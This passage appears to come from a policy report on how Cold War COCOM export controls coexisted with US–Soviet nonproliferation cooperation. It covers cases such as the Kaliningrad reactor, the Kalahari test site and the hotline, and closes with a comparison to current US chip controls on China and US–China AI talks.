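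It considered two substitutes for inspection. The first was for the Soviet Union to return the spent fuel or an equivalent amount of plutonium. The second was for the West to watch for diversion by measuring the electricity that reached West Berlin and West Germany, which was possible only because the plant would send all its electricity abroad. Either might have got around the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors, but China and other buyers could then have demanded substitutes too.

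The agencies were divided when they gave their views in May 1975:

| Agency | Position |
|---|---|
| Energy Research and Development Administration | No objection, provided safeguards applied |
| Defense Department | Probably a minimal threat, but wanted safeguards and a wider study of nuclear trade first |
| Arms control agency | Keep the decision consistent with American aims at the suppliers' conference |
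| CIA | A veto would do more harm to relations with West Germany than the sale would do to security |
| State Department | Require safeguards in COCOM only where there was a substantial risk of diversion |

Kissinger called the American position "untenable", and Ford accepted his advice to allow the reactor sale on two conditions. The reactor had to use Soviet uranium, and the Soviet Union had to give an assurance of peaceful use that covered the plutonium the reactor produced. Using Soviet uranium also removed any argument over 450 tonnes of German uranium tails.

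Ford's decision also set a general rule, which Kissinger passed on to the agencies. In future COCOM cases, the United States would require IAEA safeguards on exports to a nuclear-weapon state only if the export created a significant risk of diversion. It would still require them for communist countries without nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union could buy an ordinary power reactor without inspection, but Romania could not. China was a harder case because it had nuclear weapons but made little plutonium, which gave it more reason than the Soviet Union to divert some. The State Department left any such case for later.

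The new rule was awkward for American manufacturers, because US policy still required safeguards on their exports while European competitors no longer faced that condition. Ford ordered a study on reconciling the rule with US policy. In its notes, the Office of the Historian connects the reactor and tails decisions to Elliott and Lodal's September 1975 memorandum on the next suppliers' meeting.

Kraftwerk Union never built the Kaliningrad plant. The working group had warned early in 1975 that Soviet talks with Poland and East Germany over the power line might be deadlocked, and that the German public would blame Washington if the project failed while the American veto was still in place. Ford withdrew the veto, which at least removed that grievance.

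The reactor dispute is a better test of Soviet behaviour than the collapse of the trade agreement in January 1975, because it overlapped with the talks on nuclear export rules. Schmidt put the American demand to the Soviet leaders in October 1974, the same month Soviet officials told Ambassador Stoessel that they would discuss tighter rules. Moscow had accepted the invitation to the suppliers' conference by late December and sent a delegation to London in April. Throughout this time, the United States was using COCOM to block a nuclear sale that Brezhnev had told Schmidt was important to him. As far as the American papers record, the Soviet Union did not make its attendance depend on the reactor. It may have expected the Germans to win the argument for it, and the working group thought American policy on the sale would matter little to relations with Moscow either way.

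### Computers for Soviet physicists

An earlier dispute concerned equipment for basic research. The Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow, had a particle accelerator with more than twice the energy of its American and West European rivals, the most powerful in the world until 1972. Its experiments produced more data than the institute's computers could handle. International Computers Limited (ICL), a British manufacturer, proposed to sell the institute two large 1906A computers for more than £5 million.

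ICL waited a long time for permission. Press cuttings from February 1970 in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971) report that the British government had not yet licensed the two machines, or two others for the Soviet state planning agency. Arthur Humphreys, ICL's managing director, told a parliamentary committee that Soviet customers often ordered machines the embargo prohibited, so the company might not know whether it had really won an order. The same cuttings carried unofficial reports that Burroughs, an American competitor, had sold Moscow five computers faster than any the West had exported there before. Such rumours help explain why Europeans suspected the United States of using COCOM for commercial advantage.

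The United States objected to the Serpukhov sale. It generally feared that buyers would use large computers for military work, and the staff of a physics institute were well able to do so. But COCOM had already authorised an IBM computer for the accelerator.

Prime Minister Edward Heath raised the sale with President Nixon in December 1970, and Nixon agreed to have it re-examined. In July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the United States had withdrawn its objection after talks between officials (Hansard 1971). The settlement relied on conditions written into the contract. In October 1970 a Foreign Office minister had said that Britain wanted to make computer sales to communist countries easier, subject to adequate safeguards on how the buyers used them (Hansard 1970).

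This was a scientific sale with no direct connection to nuclear nonproliferation. But it shows that the dispute was open to compromise while East–West relations were improving, and that an ally's head of government could get the United States to reconsider an objection. Congress's atomic energy committee also took an interest in ICL's sales, and three years later Kissinger promised to keep the same committee informed about the tails negotiations.

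### Equipment for the hotline

The hotline was a direct link that Washington and Moscow had set up in 1963 for emergencies. In May 1983, when it could carry only typed messages, President Reagan proposed adding fax machines so that the two leaders could also send maps and diagrams. The Defense Department, usually the strongest advocate of the embargo, had recommended the change in a report to Congress.

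U.S. and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and Washington between August 1983 and July 1984, while COCOM had a policy of allowing no exceptions for the Soviet Union. Under the agreement, which the U.S. Department of State published as *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the United States would sell the Soviet Union terminals, encryption devices and spare parts at cost.

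The negotiators chose equipment from which the Soviet Union could learn fairly little. The facsimile machines followed an international standard and ran at 4,800 bits per second. Each encryption device was a microprocessor that combined the outgoing page with random data from an ordinary floppy disk, and the receiving device needed matching data to recover the page. Because secrecy depended on the disks, neither government had to show the other the machines it used for its own codes. The United States would provide the random data until Soviet technicians learned to produce it, after which each side would supply the other.

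*Public Law 99-85* (1985) authorised the Defense Secretary to provide Moscow with the hotline equipment, and the new link began working in 1986. Neither the law nor the hotline agreement mentions COCOM. The CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation* says the no-exceptions policy had "escape clauses", but it is not clear that the hotline used one. The hotline is good evidence that an administration that had tightened the embargo would still sell Moscow microelectronics for a joint safety purpose when both governments could specify exactly what they needed.

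### Joint research on fusion

Fusion research raised a more open-ended problem. Fusion reactors would generate energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and Soviet physicists were among the leaders in using magnetic fields to hold the hot fuel in place. On 25 October 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed to Secretary of State George Shultz that the two countries sponsor a prototype reactor together with other nations. *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (Casey and Nall, 1985) records that the news reached the CIA when the Energy Department's research director telephoned to say that the Energy Secretary wanted to speak to the agency's director, William Casey, right away.

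The Energy Department generally favoured scientific exchanges, while the White House science office was warier. A paper in the Reagan Library records their disagreement over one exchange agreement. The Energy Department had promoted it as beneficial to American science, and the National Science Foundation agreed. The science office replied that the exchanges were a significant channel for technology transfer, and doubted that the United States had learned much from them.

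John McTague, who was then running the science office, set out the administration's policy to Congress in May 1986. He testified that projects proposed mainly for diplomatic reasons, with little scientific benefit, were unproductive and lost the agencies' support. He also described a new committee that would examine strategic cooperation and technology transfer. Three days later he sent the national security adviser a memorandum on the fusion initiative. His testimony is in the Reagan Library folder *ICCUSA (Interagency Coordination Committee for US-Soviet Affairs) (Fusion, Bilateral Exchange)*, but the library withheld the memorandum on security grounds when it reviewed the folder in 2019.

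Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had by then endorsed fusion cooperation at their Geneva summit. In 1988 the United States, the Soviet Union, Western Europe and Japan began designing a fusion reactor together, called ITER. At that stage they agreed only to design it, which postponed the harder questions of who would make the components and who would learn to make them.

### Parallel restraint and shared technology

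The main work of the nonproliferation partnership raised none of these arguments. When Washington and Moscow promised not to hand over nuclear weapons, or applied the trigger list, each government restricted its own exports under its own laws, so COCOM had nothing to approve. The table compares this parallel restraint with the cases in which goods or knowledge would pass between the blocs.

| Activity | What the Soviet Union would receive | Western decision required |
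|---|---|---|
| NPT transfer ban, trigger list, suppliers' guidelines | No controlled technology | No COCOM exception |
| Enrichment for Western firms | Tails, if customers left them behind | Agreement in COCOM on which tails to return |
| Kaliningrad reactor | A power plant and perhaps some know-how | COCOM exception |
| Serpukhov institute | Two large computers | American consent in COCOM |
| Hotline | Terminals and encryption devices | Bilateral agreement and an act of Congress |
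| Fusion | Shared designs and research | Review by several US agencies |

The reactor is the only joint project for which the documents establish that a COCOM exception was needed, though the Serpukhov computers needed American consent through the same committee. The hotline and fusion cases support the looser claim that somebody in Washington had to make a special decision before technology could be transferred.

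The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied the closely related question of when the United States shares technology that makes nuclear weapons safer with a rival. One such technology is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a weapon. Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) argues that complex technologies are harder to share. One government can explain a simple device in general terms and leave the other to build its own, but a complex device requires engineers from both sides to work together closely, and they may reveal sensitive details about the weapons.

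The reactor and fusion disputes fit this argument well, since in both of them officials worried about what Soviet specialists would learn from long contact with Western ones. The hotline also fits, because its standard equipment kept such contact to a minimum. The Serpukhov and tails disputes fit less well, because the concern there was what the Soviet Union might do with the goods. An owner cannot learn how to manufacture a computer just from having a finished one, and there is nothing to learn from tails.

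A government can use inspections and promises of peaceful use to detect or discourage misuse of a computer or plutonium, but these are of little help once an engineer has learned a technique.

Complexity also does not explain why the United States gave way on the reactor, the most complicated item any of these firms tried to sell. West Germany badly wanted the sale, just as Britain wanted the Serpukhov contract and three allies wanted to get rid of their tails. In each case a friendly government opposed the US control, and the United States either withdrew its objection or prepared to compromise. The five cases suggest that a transfer to Moscow was much more likely to go ahead when a Western government also wanted it, though they are too few to prove a rule, particularly since disputes that reach a president are unusual.

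Soviet need alone carried less weight. A week after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet contacts telephoned William Whittaker, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University whose machines were cleaning up the damaged Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to Anderson's *U.S. Slow To Ease Export Controls On High-Tech Items*, they wanted robots to spare thousands of workers from radiation. COCOM had added robotics to its embargo earlier in the decade, so even rescue robots belonged to a restricted field. Equipment for verifying an AI agreement could face the same difficulty if it contained advanced chips.

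## Why nonproliferation cooperation survived crises and tighter controls

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT and founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group while the embargo was loosening, and better East–West relations could explain both the cooperation and the looser embargo. The period from 1980 to 1987 is a harder test, because COCOM's members refused to grant exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union and added new technologies to their list. If the embargo was ever going to make the Soviets less willing to help the United States on nonproliferation, it should have done so then.

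The best-documented case of the two powers acting against a possible new nuclear state came earlier, in August 1977. Bidgood describes the poor relations of that year in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Arms talks had stalled, Soviet allies were intervening in the Horn of Africa, and President Carter had made human rights a theme of his foreign policy. The case is therefore a reasonable test of whether cooperation could survive political quarrels, though not of whether it could survive a tighter embargo.

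### A test site in the Kalahari

On 6 August 1977 Moscow warned Washington that South Africa was completing a nuclear weapon and had built an underground site in the Kalahari Desert to test it. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev asked Carter for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Moscow sent similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany. The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* dates Brezhnev's letter to British prime minister James Callaghan to 8 August and reports that South Africa had drilled two 750-foot shafts.

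The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and could not press it directly. France and the United States were South Africa's main nuclear suppliers, so they could threaten to cut off supplies.

The warning carried some risk for Moscow because American officials could have asked how the Soviets knew. A Soviet satellite photographed the site in early July, but a spy in the South African Navy had probably told Moscow where to look, according to War on the Rocks. But Bidgood notes that an American satellite had also photographed the site on 4 July, a month before the warning. She leaves open when American analysts studied the pictures, and why.

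On 10 August, the State Department had no evidence of a planned test. Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, drafted a reply for Carter to send to Brezhnev (Christopher 1977, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*). He agreed that the two countries shared a "special responsibility" as parties to the NPT and permanent members of the Security Council. He asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout, and complained that Moscow had issued a press statement along with its warning, whereas Washington had avoided public comment when it raised sensitive cases with the Soviets. TASS was meanwhile accusing the United States, other NATO countries and Israel of helping South Africa to build the bomb.

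American intelligence supported the Soviet claim within days. Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, advised Christopher on 13 August that South Africa had probably built a test site, although nobody could say whether a test was close. Philip Farley, a State Department official, wanted to act before an anti-apartheid conference opened in Lagos on 22 August, because he feared that other governments would take the matter to the Security Council first. He proposed to:

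- warn the South African government on 15 August;
- ask France to join the United States in requesting an inspection of the site;
- give South Africa only a few days to agree, and end all American nuclear cooperation if it refused;
- consider an emergency meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Farley also wanted to ask Moscow to do nothing for a week that might get in the way.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the French foreign minister on 14 August that American intelligence had confirmed that the facility existed, according to the U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977). Carter privately told Brezhnev the same at about that time. France, Britain and West Germany agreed to help.

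On 19 August Vance instructed the embassy in Pretoria not to insist on an inspection, since time was short and South Africa might harden its position. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977) records that an inspection team was ready to fly. The United States would accept South Africa's word "at this time" if it affirmed that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari facility was not a test site, and that it would conduct no nuclear test of any kind. The American ambassador also conveyed Carter's warning that a test would have "most serious consequences" for relations, according to the Wilson Center's summary of the documents around Vance's 1977 *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*.

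By 22 August South Africa had given partial assurances. The U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable to the embassy in Tokyo, shows that Washington was by then consulting Israel as well as its European allies, and wanted Japan's help too. On 26 August the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) sent all three denials to its embassies.

American officials did not believe them. On 22 August Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, passed on the intelligence agencies' view that South Africa would continue its weapons programme and eventually test a bomb, but that its leaders were under no strong pressure to hurry (Brzezinski 1977, *Information Items*). Three days later, in another memorandum with the same title (Brzezinski 1977), he reported that the State Department expected South Africa to cancel or postpone the explosion but probably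 keep the programme. The department suspected that South African leaders had found publicity about the site nearly as useful as a test, since they could stockpile bombs in secret while other countries were left unsure what they had.

That forecast was good. South Africa stopped preparing the test and went on to build six bombs. IAEA inspectors oversaw the destruction of the Kalahari facility in 1993, according to VOA's *Revive Cold War Contacts to Stop Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

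"Joint pressure" overstates the cooperation, since Moscow raised the alarm and Western governments applied the pressure. White House officials told the New York Times that Carter and Brezhnev exchanged several messages and then stopped corresponding about the matter, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. The effect of Western threats is also hard to separate from that of exposure, because South Africa could no longer test without confirming what the Soviets had said.

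Soviet propaganda continued, and Moscow radio was still blaming the West on 24 August. Foreign Minister Gromyko was milder at the United Nations in September, where an American ambassador described his remarks on the subject as "careful and moderate". The same White House officials thought the episode had improved overall relations with Moscow.

### What continued after the invasion of Afghanistan

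The two governments communicated mainly through regular talks on nonproliferation. William Potter, a scholar of Soviet nuclear policy, wrote in an essay for the PIR Center that ambassadorial-level delegations met every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s and reviewed the whole range of proliferation problems. Bidgood likewise reports that the talks continued after the invasion and took place twice a year for much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

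Bidgood cites Potter's earlier work, so these two accounts are not independent. The phrase "much of" also allows for gaps, perhaps in the months after the invasion, when a gap would matter most. But Potter was writing about the talks by 1985, while they were still going on, and was struck by how well they had held up.

The two countries also kept working together in larger bodies. Potter lists the IAEA's board and general conference, the Zangger Committee and the conferences that reviewed the NPT every five years. These conferences took place in 1980 and 1985. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who had helped negotiate the treaty in the 1960s, worked with American officials at the 1985 conference.

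Soviet nonproliferation policy did not loosen as the embargo tightened. In 1985 Sergey Kislyak, a young diplomat at the Soviet mission to the United Nations, wrote a chapter for a book that Potter co-edited. He supported full-scope safeguards and strict export rules, and wrote that there was "no alternative to the NPT". The chapter was partly meant to promote Soviet policy to Western readers, but the Soviet Union's own safeguards agreement also came into force that year.

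The two countries had less success with a treaty to ban radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. American and Soviet experts spent two years on a joint draft in the late 1970s. They then defended it together against other countries that wanted to change its scope, until it dropped off the disarmament conference's agenda in the 1990s.

Cooperation on reactor safety did stop after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American and Soviet specialists had exchanged information for years before then, according to *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Talks resumed only after Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 summit. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 made them more urgent, but progress was still slow. In March 1987, NRC commissioner Frederick Bernthal led a safety team to the Soviet Union and found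 his hosts unenthusiastic about formal cooperation. In Washington, a military officer stood on a chair at a meeting and told his colleagues that they were ruining their grandchildren's lives by negotiating.

Reagan and Gorbachev called for an agreement in December 1987. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, and his Soviet counterpart signed it on the second anniversary of Chernobyl and set up ten working groups.

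| Activity | After December 1979 |
|---|---|
| US–Soviet nonproliferation talks | Continued, usually twice a year, into the late 1980s |
| Work at the IAEA and the Zangger Committee | Continued |
| NPT review conferences | Took place in 1980 and 1985 |
| Soviet safeguards | Moscow made its offer in June 1982; agreement in force June 1985 |
| Joint draft on radiological weapons | Stayed under negotiation, never became a treaty |
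| Hotline | The two governments agreed to improve it in July 1984 |
| Full meetings of the suppliers' group | Had already lapsed, for other reasons |
| Reactor safety exchanges | Stopped; new agreement in April 1988 |
| COCOM exceptions for Moscow | Stopped |
| SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles | Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone its vote |

One awkward gap in the table is the suppliers' group, where the Soviet Union had done most to tighten export rules. The group held no full meetings in the years when the embargo was strictest, so nobody can know whether a Soviet delegation would have kept attending. The talks that survived were mostly about other countries, so they did not require the United States to give Moscow any technology. The reactor safety exchanges did pass on technical knowledge, which made them an easier target for people who wanted to punish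 the Soviet Union or feared that it would learn too much.

### Trade as reward and punishment

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on conduct on another. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger adopted it in 1969, hoping that the prospect of trade and arms agreements would encourage Soviet restraint elsewhere. Later administrations dropped the theory at times but kept using trade this way. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives three reasons why COCOM's restrictions kept growing: this use of export controls as a general weapon of foreign policy, the overlap between civilian and military industry, and the pressures of American domestic politics.

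The record gives little support to the idea that American officials kept trade and politics apart:

| Date | Use of trade | Soviet or Chinese conduct at issue |
|---|---|---|
| January 1975 | Congress ties normal tariffs to emigration | Treatment of Soviet Jews |
| July 1978 | Carter refuses the TASS computer licence | Trial of Anatoly Shcharansky |
| January 1980 | Washington stops exports and presses COCOM to refuse exceptions | Invasion of Afghanistan |
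| December 1981 | Reagan bars American equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline | Martial law in Poland |
| 1985 | COCOM eases its rules for China | Better relations with the West |

None of these measures targeted nonproliferation. The American demand for safeguards on the German reactor came closest, but it was a condition on a nuclear export, not a punishment for conduct elsewhere.

The Soviet Union also had chances to link nonproliferation to its other disputes with the United States. In June 1982 Reagan extended the pipeline sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, which enraged both Moscow and West European governments. Moscow could easily have withheld its safeguards offer, but made it that same month. The timing is fairly strong evidence that Soviet leaders saw nonproliferation as in their own interest and thought using it as a bargaining chip would damage that interest.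 They were less restrained on arms control, and in November 1983 they walked out of talks on medium-range missiles after the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany.

So linkage was common, but the two governments mostly exempted nonproliferation from it. The reactor safety exchanges show that they did not exempt all nuclear cooperation.

### Why the cooperation lasted

Bidgood and Potter attribute the survival of cooperation mainly to a shared fear of new nuclear states. The Soviet Union had made the mistake of giving China nuclear help that China then used for its own weapons, and the United States learned a similar lesson about peaceful assistance from India's 1974 explosion. Bidgood notes that cooperation became more routine after the Indian test, as one would expect if fear was driving it.

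The Kalahari case also supports this explanation, because both sides accepted risks. Moscow risked exposing a spy, and Washington could have damaged its relations with South Africa, whose help it wanted in Rhodesia and Namibia.

The United States was less strict about proliferation when a friendly country was building the bomb. In 1979 it cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme. Two years later it offered Pakistan a large new aid package, because Pakistan was supporting the Afghan resistance to Soviet troops. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan thus made Washington more tolerant of Pakistan's nuclear programme, though US–Soviet talks about proliferation continued.

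Another explanation is that the cooperation required little of the superpowers, since the NPT put the main burden on other states. Cooperation was much less reliable where it would have limited the superpowers themselves, as with SALT II. The Soviet refusal to admit inspectors for the NPT's first fifteen years fits this explanation. The explanation doesn't show why Moscow eventually admitted them, although it gave up little by signing a voluntary agreement that covered only selected plants.

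Rough nuclear parity probably helped, but it cannot have been necessary, because the United States still had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union for most of the NPT negotiations. The two reached approximate equality only around 1970. More importantly, both arsenals were by then too large for a few bombs in a third country to strengthen either side much, but a new nuclear state could still drag them into a war. Parity also did not save SALT II, a treaty that depended on it.

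Participants in the cooperation, and those who have studied it most closely, stress personal ties. Timerbaev recalled "deep mutual trust" with George Bunn, his American counterpart in the 1960s. The two reached an understanding on the scope of IAEA inspections while hiking near Lake Geneva. Nicholas Redman of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which published Potter and Bidgood's book on these cases, told VOA that such relations were "absolutely key" to building the regime. Potter and Bidgood also credit agencies that argued for nonproliferation inside government, above all the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

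Diplomats may overrate the importance of diplomacy, and Potter and Bidgood work at an institute that promotes contacts of this kind. The reactor safety exchanges are also a problem for the theory, because governments stopped them even though engineers on both sides had dealt with each other for years. Personal trust seems to have helped the two sides reach better agreements faster once leaders wanted them, but there is less evidence that it changed what leaders wanted.

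The importance of confidentiality is harder to judge. Christopher plainly thought it mattered, and White House officials were impressed that Brezhnev had written privately instead of denouncing the West. Secrecy also allowed France to attend the suppliers' meetings. But cooperation survived even though TASS publicised the South African affair while the two leaders were corresponding about it, and the NPT review conferences were so large that they could hardly be kept secret. Privacy probably mattered most when one side was sharing intelligence or asking an ally to give up a sale.

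Whether cooperation continued after 1979 depended mostly on how well it addressed both governments' fear of new nuclear states and how little it required of them. The talks about third states served both governments and required little from either. The safety exchanges did less to prevent new nuclear states and transferred knowledge, so they were easier to give up. Neither factor had much to do with how strict COCOM was, which may be the main reason the embargo did so little damage to cooperation.

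### A cartel with willing customers

Coe and Vaynman combine several of these points into one theory in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (*Journal of Politics*, 2015). They describe the regime as collusion between the superpowers, and argue that it arose because early proliferation had disrupted politics within their alliances. The quarrels over West Germany and the Soviet break with China are examples.

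Coe and Vaynman's theory combines two familiar views of the NPT, as a cartel in which states with nuclear weapons force others to go without, and as a grand bargain that most countries accept because they gain from it. They argue that neither coercion nor the bargain would work alone. Some governments will try to get the bomb whatever the treaty offers, and only pressure can stop them. The superpowers have to cooperate in applying it, since a state under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other for protection. But coercion takes so many resources that they can sustain it only if most states comply willingly.

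Coe and Vaynman support the argument with evidence from the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, whereas earlier studies had found that it did not.

The theory fits the Kalahari case quite well. The United States had a great deal of influence over South Africa and the Soviet Union had none, so the Soviet Union warned of the test and the United States threatened South Africa. Neither tried to win South Africa over by tolerating the test. But South Africa kept its programme, so even successful collusion stopped the test but did not prevent a bomb. The theory fits Pakistan less well, because the United States eased its pressure when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union.

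The word "collusion" sounds more sinister than what most of the records describe, but it explains why US–Soviet hostility on other issues mattered so little. Two companies can fix prices in one market while trying to ruin each other in every other market, and their agreement lasts as long as both profit from it.

### Cooperation after the Cold War

COCOM closed in 1994, but Potter, writing after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, thought that nonproliferation cooperation had become worse in some important respects since the Cold War. The twice-yearly talks had lapsed, and no regular forum had replaced them. This decline had started long before the war. If the embargo had been holding cooperation back, its end should have helped.

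Potter described cooperation that had weakened but not collapsed. The United States helped Russia secure its nuclear weapons and materials, and the two countries worked together to extend the NPT indefinitely in 1995 and to bring back Soviet-supplied enriched uranium from other countries. But they no longer agreed on which states were dangerous or how to deal with them. Potter thought American officials had begun to sort states into "good proliferators" and "bad proliferators", and he saw similar attitudes spreading in Moscow. Supporters of nonproliferation had lost influence in both governments.

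Commercial interests had changed too. In 1985 Potter warned that the Soviet Union might become a less careful exporter if it needed the money, or if Western governments weakened the rules themselves. In 2008 Washington and Moscow, both founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, cooperated again, this time to loosen a restriction that each had once wanted to tighten. They pressed reluctant members to exempt India from the group's rules. Potter thought both were putting economic interests ahead of nonproliferation.

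By the 2018 meeting on the NPT, American and Russian delegates were trading accusations about Syria, a chemical attack in the English city of Salisbury, missile treaties and NATO's nuclear sharing. Potter and Bidgood, who attended as delegates and later wrote about the old partnership in *End of an Era* (2021), saw almost nothing left of it.

This decline cannot prove that export controls were harmless, because many things changed between 1985 and 2018, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. But export controls are unlikely to have been the main cause of the partnership's success or failure, since it did well under a strict embargo and badly without one. By 2018, the two governments no longer agreed on whom to fear and what not to sell.

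## US chip controls and US–China talks on AI

The United States now restricts China's access to advanced AI chips while talking to Beijing about the risks of AI. As in 1975, some officials handle both policies. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used meetings with Chinese officials in September 2026 to work on a channel for AI incidents. Two months later, his department helped write a rule that tightened the chip controls.

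### What the United States denies China

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that China may buy, and each sale needs an American licence. Bessent confirmed this limit in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China may not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer.

The controls also cover the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some less advanced machines in 2023 at American urging. No committee like COCOM coordinates these rules, so Washington also claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

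Other restrictions apply to named companies. Exporters need a licence to supply American technology to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and officials often refuse to grant one. The department added Huawei, which designs phones and AI chips, in 2019, the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads in 2023, and the AI developer Zhipu in January 2025. In June 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia also need a licence, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

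A Chinese developer can also rent computing power from a foreign data centre without any chip entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in November that requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.

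The law firm analysis Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

- one H200: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units
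- threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

A data centre with 760 such chips is small by current standards, so the rule should cover most rentals large enough to train a frontier model.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Officials fear that dealers there will pass the chips on to China, much as dealers in Western Europe once shipped computers on to the Soviet bloc. But the rule also removed a January 2025 control on exports of model weights, the numbers that a developer obtains by training a model. That control was the main American attempt to restrict exports of AI models themselves, and American policy now concentrates on the means of making them.

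Congress may soon go further. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and describes three bills:

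| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and gives allied governments 150 days to align their own controls |

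The Chip Security Act is a response to smuggling, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators the same day. The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an audit could hide the evidence elsewhere before the auditors came. This is a fair objection to audits, but less so to automatic location checks. COCOM's computer sales of the 1970s had the same weakness, since the sellers' staff visited on a monthly or quarterly schedule.

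### Why licensed chips did not move

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the main controls, which required licences for chips above set limits on computing speed and on how fast they could exchange data. Nvidia then designed slower models for China. BIS changed the limits in October 2023 to cover those models too, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump announced that China could buy the more powerful H200.

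The H20 reversal was at least partly a trade concession. China had restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and American manufacturers were running short. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the H20 in its magnet deal with China, and Bessent called the chip a "negotiating chip". American officials had long defended the controls on national security grounds, but these remarks signaled to Beijing that at least some of the controls were negotiable.

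China then declined to buy many of the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden functions for tracking the chip or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that it did. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. The Chip Security Act could therefore make China less willing to buy even licensed chips.

The H200 fared little better. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in total. In July an American trade official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. By December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal, although in its latest quarter it earned $2.4 billion from less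 advanced chips in China.

Bessent said in November that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. Beijing has a clear interest in that, since Chinese chipmakers need customers. It may also have hoped that waiting would get it a better chip than the H200. In either case, the shortage of H200s in China is as much Beijing's decision as Washington's, so China may not be willing to cooperate on AI in return for chips of this kind.

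### What the two governments agreed about AI

Official talks began under President Joe Biden and resumed under Trump after a gap of about two years. The table lists the main meetings and what is known about chip controls at each.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Exchange of views | China objected to them |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Decision to hold official talks | Not discussed, according to the US trade representative |
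| Washington, 24 September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Left to later negotiations |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Missing from China's account of the meeting |

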